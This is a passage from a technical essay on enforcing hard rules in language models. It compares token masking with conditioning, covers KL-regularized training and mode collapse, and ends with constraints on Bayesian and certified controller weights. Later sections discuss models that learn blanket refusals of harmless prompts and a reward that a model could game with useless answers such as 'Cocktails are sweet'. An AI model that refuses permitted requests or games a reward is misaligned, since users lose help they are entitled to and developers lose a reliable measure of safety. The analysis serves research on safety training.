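in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. This comes on top of −log A, the unavoidable cost of the ban, which is 0.63 here. Masking therefore moves the model by 1.39 in all, more than twice the necessary minimum.

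The last row of the table shows a change in off-constraint behavior. The rule does not ask for any particular final digit, yet masking halves the share of strings that end in 1. (Park and colleagues saw a similar drop, from about 90% to 30%, in a real model that they had asked for a string ending in 1.)

Longer strings make the error worse. With ten digits and the same kind of rule, masking still gives the all-zero string a probability of 1/2, while conditioning gives it 1/513.

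### When masking is exact

If every token that the mask keeps has the same completion probability, h multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor, which cancels after rescaling. Masking then gives the same distribution as conditioning at that step. *Attention Meets Reachability* also proves that the two match only in this case.

The shared probability of satisfying the rule can be less than one. Suppose the only rule is that the last of five digits must be 1. Half of the base model's outputs break this rule, but masking is still exact because the chance of breaking it is the same whatever the earlier digits are. Masking would also reproduce the painkiller table if each drug's name were a single token that ended the answer. If an explanation follows the name and the rule forbids the word "morphine" anywhere, masking is exact only if the model is equally likely to mention morphine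 after each recommendation.

*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) gives a related condition for constraints that give texts a graded score instead of a pass or fail. Step-by-step enforcement is exact if each prefix's score equals the average score of the base model's completions of that prefix.

When completion probabilities differ, the divergence at a single step is

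KL(masked ‖ conditioned) = log(average of h) − average of log(h)

with both averages taken over the tokens that the masked model would choose. For the first binary digit this comes to log(17/32) − 1/2 × log(1/16), which is 0.75 again, because the later digits add no error. *Attention Meets Reachability* derives a simpler upper bound, the log of the largest completion probability divided by the smallest. Here the ratio is 16 and the bound is log 16, or 2.77. That is far too high: with a ratio of 16, the exact expression never exceeds 0.87, whatever probabilities the base model gives the tokens. The bound is still useful when the ratio is close to one, since it then guarantees that masking is nearly exact at that step.

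The safe mass A limits masking's error over the whole output. Masking and conditioning both divide an allowed output's base-model probability by numbers no greater than one, so neither makes it less likely. They differ only in how they distribute the 1 − A of probability taken from banned outputs, so the total variation distance between them is at most 1 − A. In the binary example the limit is 0.47 and the actual distance is 0.44, so masking's error is close to the maximum. When the safe mass is close to one, the two methods produce nearly the same distribution.

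### How the errors multiply

A text of several hundred tokens gives masking several hundred chances to err. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdapTrack*, derive the combined effect by comparing two allowed outputs, s and s′. Call the total base probability of the tokens kept at a step the *allowed mass* of that step. Masking divides by the allowed mass each time, so

masked(s) / masked(s′) = base(s) / base(s′) × (product of allowed masses along s′) / (product of allowed masses along s)

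Under conditioning, the last factor would be one. Masking raises an output's probability relative to other outputs whenever it removes more probability along that output's path than along theirs.

Li and colleagues give the example of a programmer who wants the rank of a matrix in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The model gives the highest probability, 57.44%, to matrix_rank, which no longer exists in that version. The correct replacement, linalg.matrix_rank, has 19.21%, and matrix_power, which does something else, has 0.20%. The mask allows the opening "matrix" because several existing functions start that way. After "matrix_", the model gives "rank" a probability of 99.59%, and the mask removes it. The tokens still allowed have at most 0.41% between them, so renormalizing makes each one more than 240 times as likely. As a result, matrix_power ends up with a probability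 of 57.70% and the correct function with 20.12%. Conditioning would have kept the correct function about 96 times as likely as matrix_power.

Most of the error here came from a single step, but smaller errors can also accumulate. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* considers three random binary digits that must contain exactly one 1. The three allowed strings should have probability 1/3 each, but masking gives 100 a probability of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. With ten digits, each allowed string should have probability 1/10, but masking puts the 1 in first place with probability 1/2 and in last place with probability 1/512. This happens because, until the 1 appears, each digit except the last has a 1/2 chance of being the 1.

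In ordinary text, if the mask removes 1% of the probability at each of 500 steps in an output, that output's probability relative to one where the mask removes nothing rises about 150-fold. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) describes this amplification as exponential in length. The amplification grows only while the mask keeps removing probability, and in the 32-string example the mask removes nothing once the string has opened with 1.

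Lipkin and colleagues use the same products to measure how badly masking misjudges a particular output:

filtered(s) / masked(s) = (product of allowed masses along s) / A

For 00000 the product is 1/16 and the ratio is 2/17, so masking produces this string 8.5 times too often. A masking system already computes each allowed mass in order to rescale, so it can also multiply the masses together as it generates the string. A is rarely known, but the product averages to A over many masked outputs, so a sample of those outputs can be used to estimate it. Several correction methods use the products as weights.

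However, a falling product reveals a problem late. Lipkin and colleagues give the example of a model that must not use words longer than five characters and has written "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". The mask had caused no trouble until then, but now no good continuation exists. Only the completion probability could have revealed the problem earlier.

Computing the completion probability exactly is usually infeasible. Under a uniform base model, it is the number of allowed completions divided by the number of all completions, so computing it requires counting. Nie and colleagues prove that for general grammars this task is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. This holds even for a base model that ignores context. The problem is harder still for a neural network, because each of its predictions depends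 on all the preceding text.

Rough estimates of completion probabilities are good enough for rules that the base model usually obeys, but rules that it usually breaks require very accurate ones. Nie and colleagues show that if each estimate at a step is within δ of the true value, and the tokens kept have an average completion probability of h̄, the corrected distribution at that step is within δ / (h̄ − δ) of the exact one in total variation. When δ is 0.05 and h̄ is 0.95, this bound is about 0.06. When h̄ is 0.06, the bound is 5, which guarantees nothing because total variation never exceeds one.

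### Openings that rarely end safely

Most of this theory was written for grammars and other formats. Applied to safety rules, it predicts that masking will produce more answers that begin badly and end awkwardly than resampling would. This prediction is an inference from the formulas, not a measured result.

Suppose a base model opens its answer to a risky request with "Sure" 60% of the time and "I can't" 40% of the time. Answers that open with "Sure" end safely in 5% of cases, and those that open with "I can't" in 99%. The probability of a safe answer is therefore 0.03 + 0.396, or 0.426. Conditioning on a safe answer would reduce the share that open with "Sure" to 0.03 / 0.426, or 7%. A mask that forbids dangerous words leaves that share at 60%, because it acts only when those words are about to appear, late in the answer. In most of the answers that open with "Sure", it then has to block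 the ending the model would have written. The answer may promise instructions and then break off, change the subject or put a strange word in place of the forbidden one. Similarly, when Melcer and colleagues banned a vowel, some masked texts began normally and then became garbled.

The ratio formula also suggests a less visible risk when the list of forbidden words is incomplete. Masking favors outputs along which it has removed a lot of probability, namely those where forbidden words were repeatedly likely to come next. Some of these outputs will express the same dangerous content in words the list omits. Conditioning also raises their probability, but only by the factor 1/A that applies to every allowed output.

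The prediction assumes that prefixes that are harmless in themselves differ in how often they lead to harm. Developers of safety monitors already make this assumption. According to Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), the developers of one such monitor, Qwen3Guard-Stream, labeled its training data by generating several continuations of each prefix and estimating the prefix's risk from the share that were unsafe. These labels would be little use if all harmless-looking prefixes carried the same risk.

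The effect should be largest for disguised harmful requests and other prompts with a low safe mass, since the 1 − A limit keeps it small on ordinary prompts. It also depends on the mask checking only for forbidden words. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a classifier to predict the chance that the base model will finish a prefix safely, and removes any next token that would bring this chance below a chosen threshold. With accurate predictions and a threshold of 10%, this mask would remove "Sure" in the example above before the answer began.

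## Theory: training toward a hard constraint with a KL penalty

Masking and resampling have to run a checker every time someone uses the model, while fine-tuning builds the rule into the weights. This is usually done with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a checker gives each one a reward of 1 if it obeys the rule and 0 if it does not, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. A KL penalty discourages drift from the base model. If training could set the probability of every answer freely, it would arrive almost exactly at the filtered distribution. A real network can end up far from that distribution and give much less varied answers.

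### The objective and its ideal solution

For a single prompt, training looks for the distribution q that maximizes

J(q) = (pass rate of q) − β × KL(q ‖ base)

The pass rate is the probability that an answer obeys the rule, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

When β is zero, only the pass rate counts. A model that always answers ibuprofen then scores 1, but so does every other mixture of the three allowed painkillers. Dymetman calls this a degeneracy, since infinitely many distributions share the top score. Any positive β breaks the tie in favor of the filtered distribution, which has the smallest divergence from the base model among those that never break the rule. It also makes a small leak worthwhile, so the best solution overall is an exponential tilt like the one in the hospital example:

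tilted(y) = base(y) × exp(1/β) / Z if y is allowed, and base(y) / Z if it is not

Here 1/β plays the part of λ, and the hospital's limit of 5% morphine corresponds to a β of 0.64. Substituting the tilt into the objective gives

J(q) = β × (log Z − KL(q ‖ tilted))

Z is the same for every q, so the best q is the one closest to the tilted distribution in reverse KL, even when a network can represent only some distributions. Training with a pass-or-fail reward and a KL penalty therefore fits a model to the tilted distribution.

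As β approaches zero, the tilted distribution approaches the filtered one. If μ is the pass rate of the tilted distribution, the total variation distance between the two is 1 − μ and KL(filtered ‖ tilted) is −log μ. Both go to zero as μ approaches one. The reverse divergence, KL(tilted ‖ filtered), is infinite at every positive β.

Because of this asymmetry, dropping β and minimizing KL(model ‖ filtered) directly does not work. That divergence is infinite for every model that ends in a softmax. A model that recommends morphine once in a trillion answers scores the same as one that recommends it half the time, so the objective gives training no direction in which to improve.

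### Choosing β by pass rate

The value of β says little by itself about how often the trained model will obey the rule. With a pass-or-fail reward, Dymetman derives exact formulas that connect β to the target pass rate μ and to the KL cost, meaning the divergence of the tilted distribution from the base model:

β = 1 / (log(μ / (1 − μ)) + log((1 − A) / A))

KL cost = μ × log(μ / A) + (1 − μ) × log((1 − μ) / (1 − A))

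The first three values of β below are Dymetman's. The last row is closer to a safety rule on ordinary prompts, which the base model already obeys 99% of the time.

| Base pass rate A | Target pass rate μ | β | KL cost in nats | Upper limit of the cost, −log A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | infinite | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.43 | 0.007 | 0.010 |

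In the third row the base model already meets the target, so the ideal penalty is infinite and training should not change the model. The second and fourth rows have nearly the same β because a tilt multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β), which is about ten in both cases.

Dymetman recommends that developers choose μ, estimate A by running the checker on a batch of the base model's answers, and calculate β from the two. Safe RLHF, a training method that *BSO* (2026) describes, similarly starts from a limit on harm and adjusts the strength of the penalty during training.

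However, the same β applies to many prompts. On a jailbreak that the base model resists only 10% of the time, a β of 0.43 yields a pass rate of 53%. Raising that to 99.9% requires a β of 0.11. In the ideal theory, the smaller β does almost no harm on ordinary prompts, where the KL divergence from the base model cannot exceed 0.010 nats.

Practitioners often use a much lower β. Most of the reinforcement learning methods that Kruszewski and colleagues compared used a β of 0 or 0.001, and the setting they labeled "high" was 0.1. At 0.001, the tilt multiplies the odds of passing by e^1000, so the tilted and filtered distributions are practically identical. Some safety training drops the penalty altogether. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) does this on the ground that the penalty conflicts with the safety objective. It protects general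 abilities by restricting the direction of each weight update instead.

### When the ideal is out of reach

To reproduce the filtered distribution, a network would have to learn the completion probabilities that masking ignores, which is presumably hard. Dymetman cites proofs that for some base models and simple checkers, no standard token-by-token model can match the filtered distribution. Memorizing one allowed answer is far easier, because the model only has to give high probability to a single token at each step.

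What training does in this situation depends on how the objective ranks the models that the network can represent. For any two of them,

J(q₁) − J(q₂) = (difference in pass rate) − β × (difference in KL from the base model)

In the painkiller example, the leaky copy, which still answers morphine 1% of the time, has a divergence of 0.18 from the base model. The narrow copy, which always answers ibuprofen, has a divergence of 0.92. The narrow copy's pass rate is 0.01 higher and its divergence is 0.74 higher, so it scores better whenever β is below 0.014. At a β of 0.001, removing the 1% leak raises the score by more than losing every answer except ibuprofen lowers it. The filtered distribution would score higher than both copies, but training cannot produce it if the network cannot represent it.

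Dymetman uses this ranking to predict *mode collapse*, in which training concentrates the model on fewer and fewer allowed outputs as β shrinks. The tilt, the limit, the infinite divergence and the ranking formula are theorems, but the prediction is qualitative, as Dymetman acknowledges. It assumes that, among the models a network can represent, those with the highest pass rates concentrate on few outputs, and that training finds them. Nobody has proved either assumption for large language models.

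### Twenty-seven strings

Dymetman illustrated the prediction with a model small enough that every quantity can be computed exactly. Its outputs are the 27 strings of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A string is allowed if its first and last symbols match, which is true of 9 strings. The base model samples each symbol conditioned on all the earlier ones, and produces an allowed string about 35% of the time. The trained model is a *bigram* model, which conditions only on the previous symbol. It samples the last symbol without access to the first, so it cannot represent the filtered distribution.

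At each of several values of β, Dymetman ran 8,000 steps of gradient ascent on the objective.

| β | Entropy in nats | Most probable strings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%) |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

*Entropy* measures how widely a distribution spreads, and its exponential is roughly the number of outputs in regular use. As the pass rate rose to nearly 100%, the entropy fell from about 3.1 (22 strings) to 0.04 (barely more than one). The filtered distribution has an entropy of 2.0 (about seven strings). The total variation distance from the filtered distribution fell at first, as forbidden strings lost probability, then rose and settled near 0.67. Dymetman found a different bigram model within 0.37 of the filtered distribution by minimizing that distance directly. The pattern was the same for eight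 randomly generated base models.

The experiment confirms that a small β can produce a collapse, but the limits of the bigram model explain only part of that collapse. A bigram model that always obeys the rule can produce at most three strings, because each middle symbol must always lead to the same last symbol. One such model copies its first symbol twice and so produces 000, 111 and 222. If it kept them in their original proportions, its distance from the filtered distribution would be about 0.49, since the other six allowed strings hold 49% of that distribution. It would pass just as often as a model that writes only 000, and its divergence from the base model would be about 0.4 nats lower, so it would score higher at every positive β. The limits of the model and the pressure to comply therefore explain the drop from nine strings to three, but the further drop to one happened because gradient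 ascent missed a better solution.

Dymetman found more direct evidence that optimization alone can cause collapse. A model that could see all the earlier symbols could represent the filtered distribution exactly, but training it from the base model still led to collapse when β was small. The steep early gain in pass rate pushed the model toward a single string before the penalty had much effect. Starting from a solution for a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse, which suggests that developers should lower β in stages.

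### How gradient steps favor the likeliest answer

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why ordinary training narrows a model that could stay broad. They consider a model with one adjustable score per answer and a softmax that turns the scores into probabilities. If training follows the gradient of the average reward, each score changes at the rate

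(probability of the answer) × (its reward − the current average reward)

The three allowed painkillers all earn a reward of 1, but ibuprofen's score rises fastest because ibuprofen is already the most probable. Its lead grows, and so does its advantage at the next step. Solving the equation for the painkiller example, with no KL penalty, gives these probabilities:

| Answer | Base model | Tilt, morphine at 1% | Gradient, morphine at 1% | Gradient, morphine at 0.1% |
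|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen | 0.40 | 0.495 | 0.687 | 0.850 |
| Paracetamol | 0.24 | 0.297 | 0.198 | 0.101 |
| Naproxen | 0.16 | 0.198 | 0.105 | 0.048 |
| Morphine | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

Paracetamol and naproxen, which the rule allows, end up less probable than before training. If training continued forever, the probability of ibuprofen would approach 1.

Sinha and colleagues overstate their result when they describe this outcome as inevitable under any optimization algorithm. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) compares the ordinary update with the *natural policy gradient*, which measures the size of a step by the change in the probabilities instead of the change in the scores. The natural version does not multiply each update by the answer's own probability. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the resulting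 distribution, which is the starting distribution times an exponential of accumulated reward. With a pass-or-fail reward, this is exactly the tilt, which leaves the odds among allowed answers unchanged. The narrowing therefore comes from the combination of the ordinary gradient step and the reward.

A KL penalty counteracts the narrowing but may be too weak to stop it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because the best solution gives every action a nonzero probability. That guarantee is very weak, because the bigram model that produced 000 in 99.6% of cases also gave every string a nonzero probability. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) analyzes training with a penalty and still finds a bias toward correct answers that the base model already favored. Those answers are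 more likely to gain probability, and they gain more of it.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to the target distribution instead. If two answers earn the same reward, the tilt leaves their relative odds where the base model put them, so a good answer that was rare stays rare at every β. Even perfect training would yield a concentrated model if the base model was concentrated.

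Whether this counts as collapse depends on the standard of comparison. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) defines collapse as a loss of variety among correct answers relative to the starting model, and by that definition the filtered distribution has not collapsed. That definition suits a safety rule, which is meant to remove some answers without changing the relative probabilities of the others. GX-Chen and colleagues' complaint still applies to tasks such as designing molecules, where developers want many different solutions and have no special reason to preserve the base model's preferences.

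### A refusal that always passes

Dymetman's argument is about checkers for correct answers, as in mathematics, where a model that concentrates on one answer per problem must still find a correct one. A rule that only forbids harmful content is much easier to satisfy, because a reply such as "I can't help with that" passes on every prompt, and the network can learn to write it without understanding the request. The assumption that concentrated solutions are easy to learn is therefore more plausible for safety than for mathematics.

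How much a blanket refusal would gain depends on the prompt. It raises the pass rate by 1 − A, and its divergence from the base model is −log r, where r is the base model's probability of giving that refusal. It therefore outscores the unchanged base model whenever

β < (1 − A) / (−log r)

If the base model resists a jailbreak 10% of the time, half of those times with the standard refusal, then r is 0.05 and a blanket refusal scores higher than no change for any β below 0.30. On an ordinary prompt with A at 0.99 and r at 0.001, β would have to be below 0.0014. At a β of 0.1, refusal therefore scores higher than no change on the jailbreak but not on the ordinary prompt, while at 0.001 it scores higher on both. The filtered distribution would score higher still on the ordinary prompt, with a KL divergence from the base model of only 0.010 nats, so blanket refusal is a risk there only if training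 cannot find something close to that distribution.

These thresholds assume that training includes both harmful and harmless prompts. If developers train only on harmful prompts, the KL penalty covers only those prompts, and nothing in the objective penalizes refusing harmless ones. Because the network uses the same weights for both, training can then make it refuse harmless prompts too. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) attributes this spillover to similarities in how the network processes toxic and harmless prompts, and reports that the probability of refusing normal prompts reached about 10% during training.

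*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar et al., 2025) reports a collapse of this kind in a small open model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Early runs used only harmful prompts and rewarded any answer that a moderation classifier rated harmless. The reward soon leveled off, the answers became much shorter, and the model began refusing harmless and ambiguous requests as well. The final recipe, which used a β of 0.001, added harmless prompts with a separate reward for helpfulness. Answers grew longer again, and the balance between safety and refusals improved.

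This result fits the prediction but does not confirm the mechanism, because the comparison varied the prompts and not β. Either a weak penalty or spillover between similar prompts could explain it. The result still shows that the easy solution is a problem in practice, and that a developer can remove it by changing what counts as passing.

*Self-ReSET* (2026) builds that change into a pass-or-fail reward. Any safe answer to a harmful prompt passes, but an answer to a harmless prompt must be safe and must not be a refusal. The model can still pass on every harmful prompt by giving the same refusal, so its answers to those prompts may become less varied. Losing variety matters less here than in mathematics, because few users need several differently worded refusals. Losing safe answers that offer partial help would matter more. To encourage such answers, OpenAI's method in *From Hard Refusals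 to Safe-Completions* (2025) gives a high reward only to answers that are both safe and helpful, so a bare refusal scores low. Reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason about a user's intent reduces refusals of harmless requests, but only partly, according to *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026).

Graded rewards cause a further problem because, as GX-Chen and colleagues point out, the tilt turns a linear difference in reward into an exponential difference in probability. If a safety classifier scores a flat refusal at 0.99 and a careful, useful answer at 0.98, a β of 0.001 multiplies the odds in favor of the refusal by e^10, or about 22,000. The ideal solution would almost always refuse, even though both scores count as safe. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues' reward avoids part of this problem by giving the full reward to every answer whose harm scores are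 all below 0.1.

### Other divergences and their price in compliance

Unlike reverse KL, forward KL can take the filtered distribution as its target, because KL(filtered ‖ model) is finite for ordinary softmax models. It also requires no β. One way to reduce it is to sample answers from the base model, discard those that break the rule, and train the network to imitate the rest. A model that gives some allowed answers too little probability then has a high loss, which removes the incentive to collapse.

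The drawback of forward KL is weaker compliance, because it barely penalizes small leaks, as the leaky copy showed. If the network cannot fit both the rule and the full range of allowed answers, training will preserve the range but leave many violations. In Dymetman's bigram experiment, the model with the lowest forward divergence scored 1.02, compared with 6.3 for the collapsed model. But it would be almost worthless as a safety measure, because it obeyed the rule only 39% of the time, hardly more than the base model's 35%.

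Kruszewski and colleagues therefore use a family of divergences with a setting α that runs from forward KL, near 0, to reverse KL, near 1. Dymetman, a co-author of that work, cites it in support of the case for alternatives. They prove that each divergence in between splits into two parts:

(1 − μ^α) / (α × (1 − α)) + μ^α × (divergence of the model's allowed answers from the filtered distribution)

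Here μ is the trained model's pass rate. The first part penalizes leaks, and the second penalizes wrong proportions among allowed answers. For a model that passes 90% of the time, the leak penalty is 0.11 near forward KL, 0.21 at α = 0.5, 1.0 at α = 0.9 and 10 at α = 0.99. The second part stays finite for every α, so the total penalty near reverse KL depends almost entirely on the pass rate, and the pressure toward collapse returns.

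Their small example has two allowed outputs, equally likely in the filtered distribution, and one forbidden output. The first model gives the allowed outputs 33% each, so it passes 66% of the time. The second gives them 80% and 10%, so it passes 90% of the time. Forward KL is lower for the first model (0.42 against 0.57), while at α = 0.5 the divergence is lower for the second (0.58 against 0.75). Their theorem-proving experiments also showed a trade-off between accuracy on one attempt and coverage over many. No value of α is right for every purpose, but a developer who worries more about a single dangerous answer than about losing variety should choose a high one.

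*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that the field has neglected alternatives to reverse KL as a cure for lost diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues warn, however, that combining a reward with a forward-KL penalty is not equivalent to fitting a model by forward KL, and the solution can still be concentrated. Switching to a forward-KL penalty also weakens compliance. In the painkiller example with a β of 0.1, the optimal distribution recommends morphine in 1.8% of answers under the forward-KL penalty, compared with about one in 90,000 under the standard reverse-KL penalty.

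Several other proposals alter the reward to spread probability more evenly over the answers that pass. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the current probability of the outcome, which makes equally rewarded outcomes equally likely. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) also pushes correct answers toward equal probability. These methods suit problems where all passing answers are about equally good, but not a rule that only forbids harm, because many useless answers also pass. For example, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues list the reply "Cocktails are sweet" among the ways a model could exploit a reward based on such a rule when asked about Molotov cocktails.

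*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defends reverse KL with the example of a model that has an old skill and a new one that training is meant to improve. Forward KL makes the model cover the new target and takes probability away from the old skill, whereas reverse KL can adjust the new behavior and leave the old one intact. This argument is strong when the training examples lack the old behavior. It is weaker when the target is the filtered distribution, which contains all the base model's allowed answers to each training prompt, but it still applies to prompts that training leaves out.

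Developers can recover the lost compliance by keeping a filter in place after training, as Kim, Thonet and colleagues do. In forward KL, discarding the remaining violations removes exactly the leak penalty, −log μ. For the best forward-KL bigram model, this would reduce the divergence from 1.02 to about 0.08, at an average of 2.6 attempts per accepted string. Filtering the base model directly takes only 2.9 attempts and gives the filtered distribution exactly, so training has little benefit in this case. Training becomes worthwhile when the base model rarely obeys the rule and the network can learn to obey it. For example, raising the pass rate from 1% to 50% cuts the average from 100 attempts to two.

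## Restricting the weights: theory and small networks

Fine-tuning moves a model's weights to a new setting that breaks the rule less often. With a Bayesian neural network, developers can instead condition the distribution over weights to exclude every setting that breaks the rule. Unlike an output filter, this can have side effects on the response to any prompt, because each setting of the weights determines the responses to all prompts.

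### Rejecting a network for one answer

Suppose ten copies of a medical model are equally probable. Two of them recommend morphine for a patient with back pain, and both are among the five that would order a blood test for a different patient, who has a fever. A filter on outputs would block the morphine recommendations and leave the probability of the blood test at 50%. Rejecting the two copies leaves eight, of which three order the test, so its probability falls to 37.5%. The covariance identity gives the same answer when the averages are taken over weight settings. The covariance is 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.5, or −0.1, and dividing by the safe mass of 0.8 gives a shift of −0.125. If only one of the two rejected copies had ordered the blood test, the test's probability would have stayed at 50%.

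A filter on outputs has a separate safe mass for each prompt, but a restriction on weights has only one, since a setting must be safe on every prompt that the rule covers. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* notes that this mass can be no larger than the share of settings that are safe on the worst single prompt. It can be much smaller. If 2% of the settings are unsafe on each of 100 prompts, the safe mass is 0.98 when the same settings fail on every prompt, 0.13 when the failures are independent, and possibly zero when different settings fail on different prompts. A smaller safe mass allows larger shifts in behavior, so a rule that covers many prompts can have larger side effects.

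### Cutting a bell curve

Real weights vary continuously. Take one weight, x, that follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and suppose that every setting with x above 1 is unsafe. Write φ(c) for the height of the curve at the cutoff c and Φ(c) for the share of probability below it. After truncation and rescaling,

new mean = −φ(c) / Φ(c)

new variance = 1 − c × φ(c) / Φ(c) − (φ(c) / Φ(c))²

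At c = 1 the safe mass Φ(c) is 0.841 and the ratio is 0.288, so the mean moves to −0.288 and the variance falls to 0.630.

Now add another weight, y, that the rule does not mention. If its correlation with x is r, then y is r × x plus an independent part with variance 1 − r². The cut changes only the part that comes from x:

new mean of y = r × (new mean of x)

new variance of y = 1 − r² + r² × (new variance of x)

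| | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Any weight before the cut | 0 | 1 |
| x after the cut | −0.288 | 0.630 |
| y after the cut, correlation 0.8 | −0.230 | 0.763 |
| y after the cut, independent of x | 0 | 1 |

Any prediction that depends on the correlated weight therefore tends to shift, and its uncertainty falls. The shift in y is a sound inference if the best value of x really is below 1. But if the rule only forbids larger values, the best x is still above 1 in 16% of cases. The best y averages 1.22 in those cases, so lowering the mean of y from 0 to −0.230 moves it the wrong way.

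### Probability drains from the boundary

The effect is less intuitive when a rule restricts many correlated weights at once. Suppose every weight follows a standard normal distribution, every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and the rule requires all the weights to be at least zero.

| Number of weights | Safe mass | Density of one weight at zero | Mean of one weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
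| 2 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 1.03 |

If the weights were independent, the last two columns would stay at 0.80 in every row. When they are correlated, each added weight pushes the others away from zero, even though the most probable combination is still all zeros. This happens because the rule discards any draw that contains a negative weight. If one weight is close to zero, its partners are about as likely to be negative as positive, so the draw is often discarded. If that weight is large, its partners are probably positive too, so the draw is usually kept.

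Zhou, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Mass-shifting phenomenon of truncated multivariate normal priors*, prove that this can continue until almost nothing is left near the boundary. They consider weights in a sequence, each correlated only with neighbors fewer than K places away. For large enough K, the probability that the first weight lies within δ of zero is at most

constant × δ × √(log K) / K^G

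where G is a positive number that depends on the correlations. The bound goes to zero as K grows. The proof needs strong correlations, of at least 0.5 between all such neighbors. Without truncation, or without correlation, the probability would not depend on the number of weights at all.

The theorem matters in practice because the right answer often lies on the boundary. Zhou and colleagues estimated a curve that never falls, such as the response to an increasing dose of a drug. They built it from 50 pieces whose coefficients had to be at least zero. Where the true curve is flat, the right coefficients are close to zero, where truncation removes probability. With 100 data points, the method worked well for a steadily rising curve. For a curve that was flat over the first 60% of its range, the estimate was badly biased, and the 95% credible intervals (ranges that should contain the truth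 with 95% probability) missed the true curve over much of the range. With 500 data points, making the model more flexible by using 250 coefficients instead of 50 increased the bias.

The rule in this example is true, since the real curve never falls. Filtering outputs by a true rule always brings the model closer to the truth in KL divergence. Truncating the weights raises the density at the true coefficients by a factor of one over the safe mass, but it raises the density at every other allowed setting by the same factor, and most of those settings lie farther from the boundary. Predictions average over all the allowed settings, so truncating the weights by a true rule can still produce confident errors.

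The theorem explains the bias only approximately. It applies only when correlations are zero beyond a certain distance, but the distribution Zhou and colleagues obtained after training had small correlations everywhere. They show that, under mild conditions, this distribution is close to the form the theorem requires.

Their remedy changes the distribution before the cut by multiplying each coefficient by two random scales, one shared by all the coefficients and one of its own. Both scales follow a half-Cauchy distribution, which peaks at zero and has a long tail, so a coefficient can shrink almost to nothing or stay large. In tests with 300 training points, the shared scale alone reduced the bias but could not follow the change from flat to rising. Using both kinds of scale gave the best fit and the lowest prediction error.

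The problem persists despite this remedy. Rosen and Xu (2026), in *Constrained Weighted Bayesian Bootstrap*, ran 2,500 simulated trials with 30 coefficients constrained to be nonnegative and never decrease from one to the next. The true sequence had two flat stretches. For many existing methods, 95% intervals contained the true value too rarely where the sequence was flat or changed slope. Rosen and Xu's own method repeatedly gives the data random weights and finds the best allowed fit each time, so a solution can lie exactly on the boundary. The problem was smallest with this method, but it did not disappear.

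### Certified boxes of safe weights

Truncating to the safe set requires knowing which settings are safe. The networks in Lechner and colleagues' certified boxes are controllers, which read the state of a physical system at each moment and choose an action. A series of individually harmless actions can still lead to a crash, so proving that each action is safe would not be enough.

The proof therefore relies on an *invariant*, a region of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system cannot leave under any network in the box. A separate neural network learns the outline of such a region. A constraint solver then searches for a counterexample, meaning a state in the region and a network in the box that would move the system out of the region from that state. If the solver finds one, the counterexample is added to the training data and the search continues.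 If the solver proves that the region meets all three conditions, every network in the box keeps the system safe for an unlimited time. Lechner and colleagues then enlarge the box and repeat the search until a proof fails or time runs out.

They tried this on an unstable linear system, a pendulum that must stay upright, and a vehicle that must avoid an approaching intruder. Each controller had one layer of 16 hidden units. When only the output layer had random weights, the method certified boxes reaching 2 standard deviations (2σ) from each weight's average on all three tasks. When all the weights were random, the largest certified boxes reached 0.5σ for the linear system and 1.5σ for the other two. Simpler versions of the search certified as little as 0.2σ on some of these tasks, or nothing. A box can therefore be small because the prover is limited, not because the weights outside it are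 unsafe, and rejecting those weights discards safe networks along with unsafe ones.

A box that allows most values of a single weight can still exclude most combinations of many weights. The table shows the effect of truncating independent, normally distributed weights to a box.

| Box radius | Probability kept for one weight | Probability kept for 100 weights | New standard deviation | True values inside a "95%" interval |
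|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 95% | 1% | 0.88σ | 92% |
| 1.5σ | 87% | 0.00006% | 0.74σ | 85% |
| 0.5σ | 38% | practically zero | 0.28σ | 42% |
| 0.2σ | 16% | practically zero | 0.12σ | 18% |

Because the weights are independent, a system can redraw each one separately until it falls inside its range, so the values in the third column do not imply slow sampling. At 2σ, each weight also keeps its average and loses only 12% of its spread, so a tiny safe mass does not necessarily mean that behavior has changed drastically.

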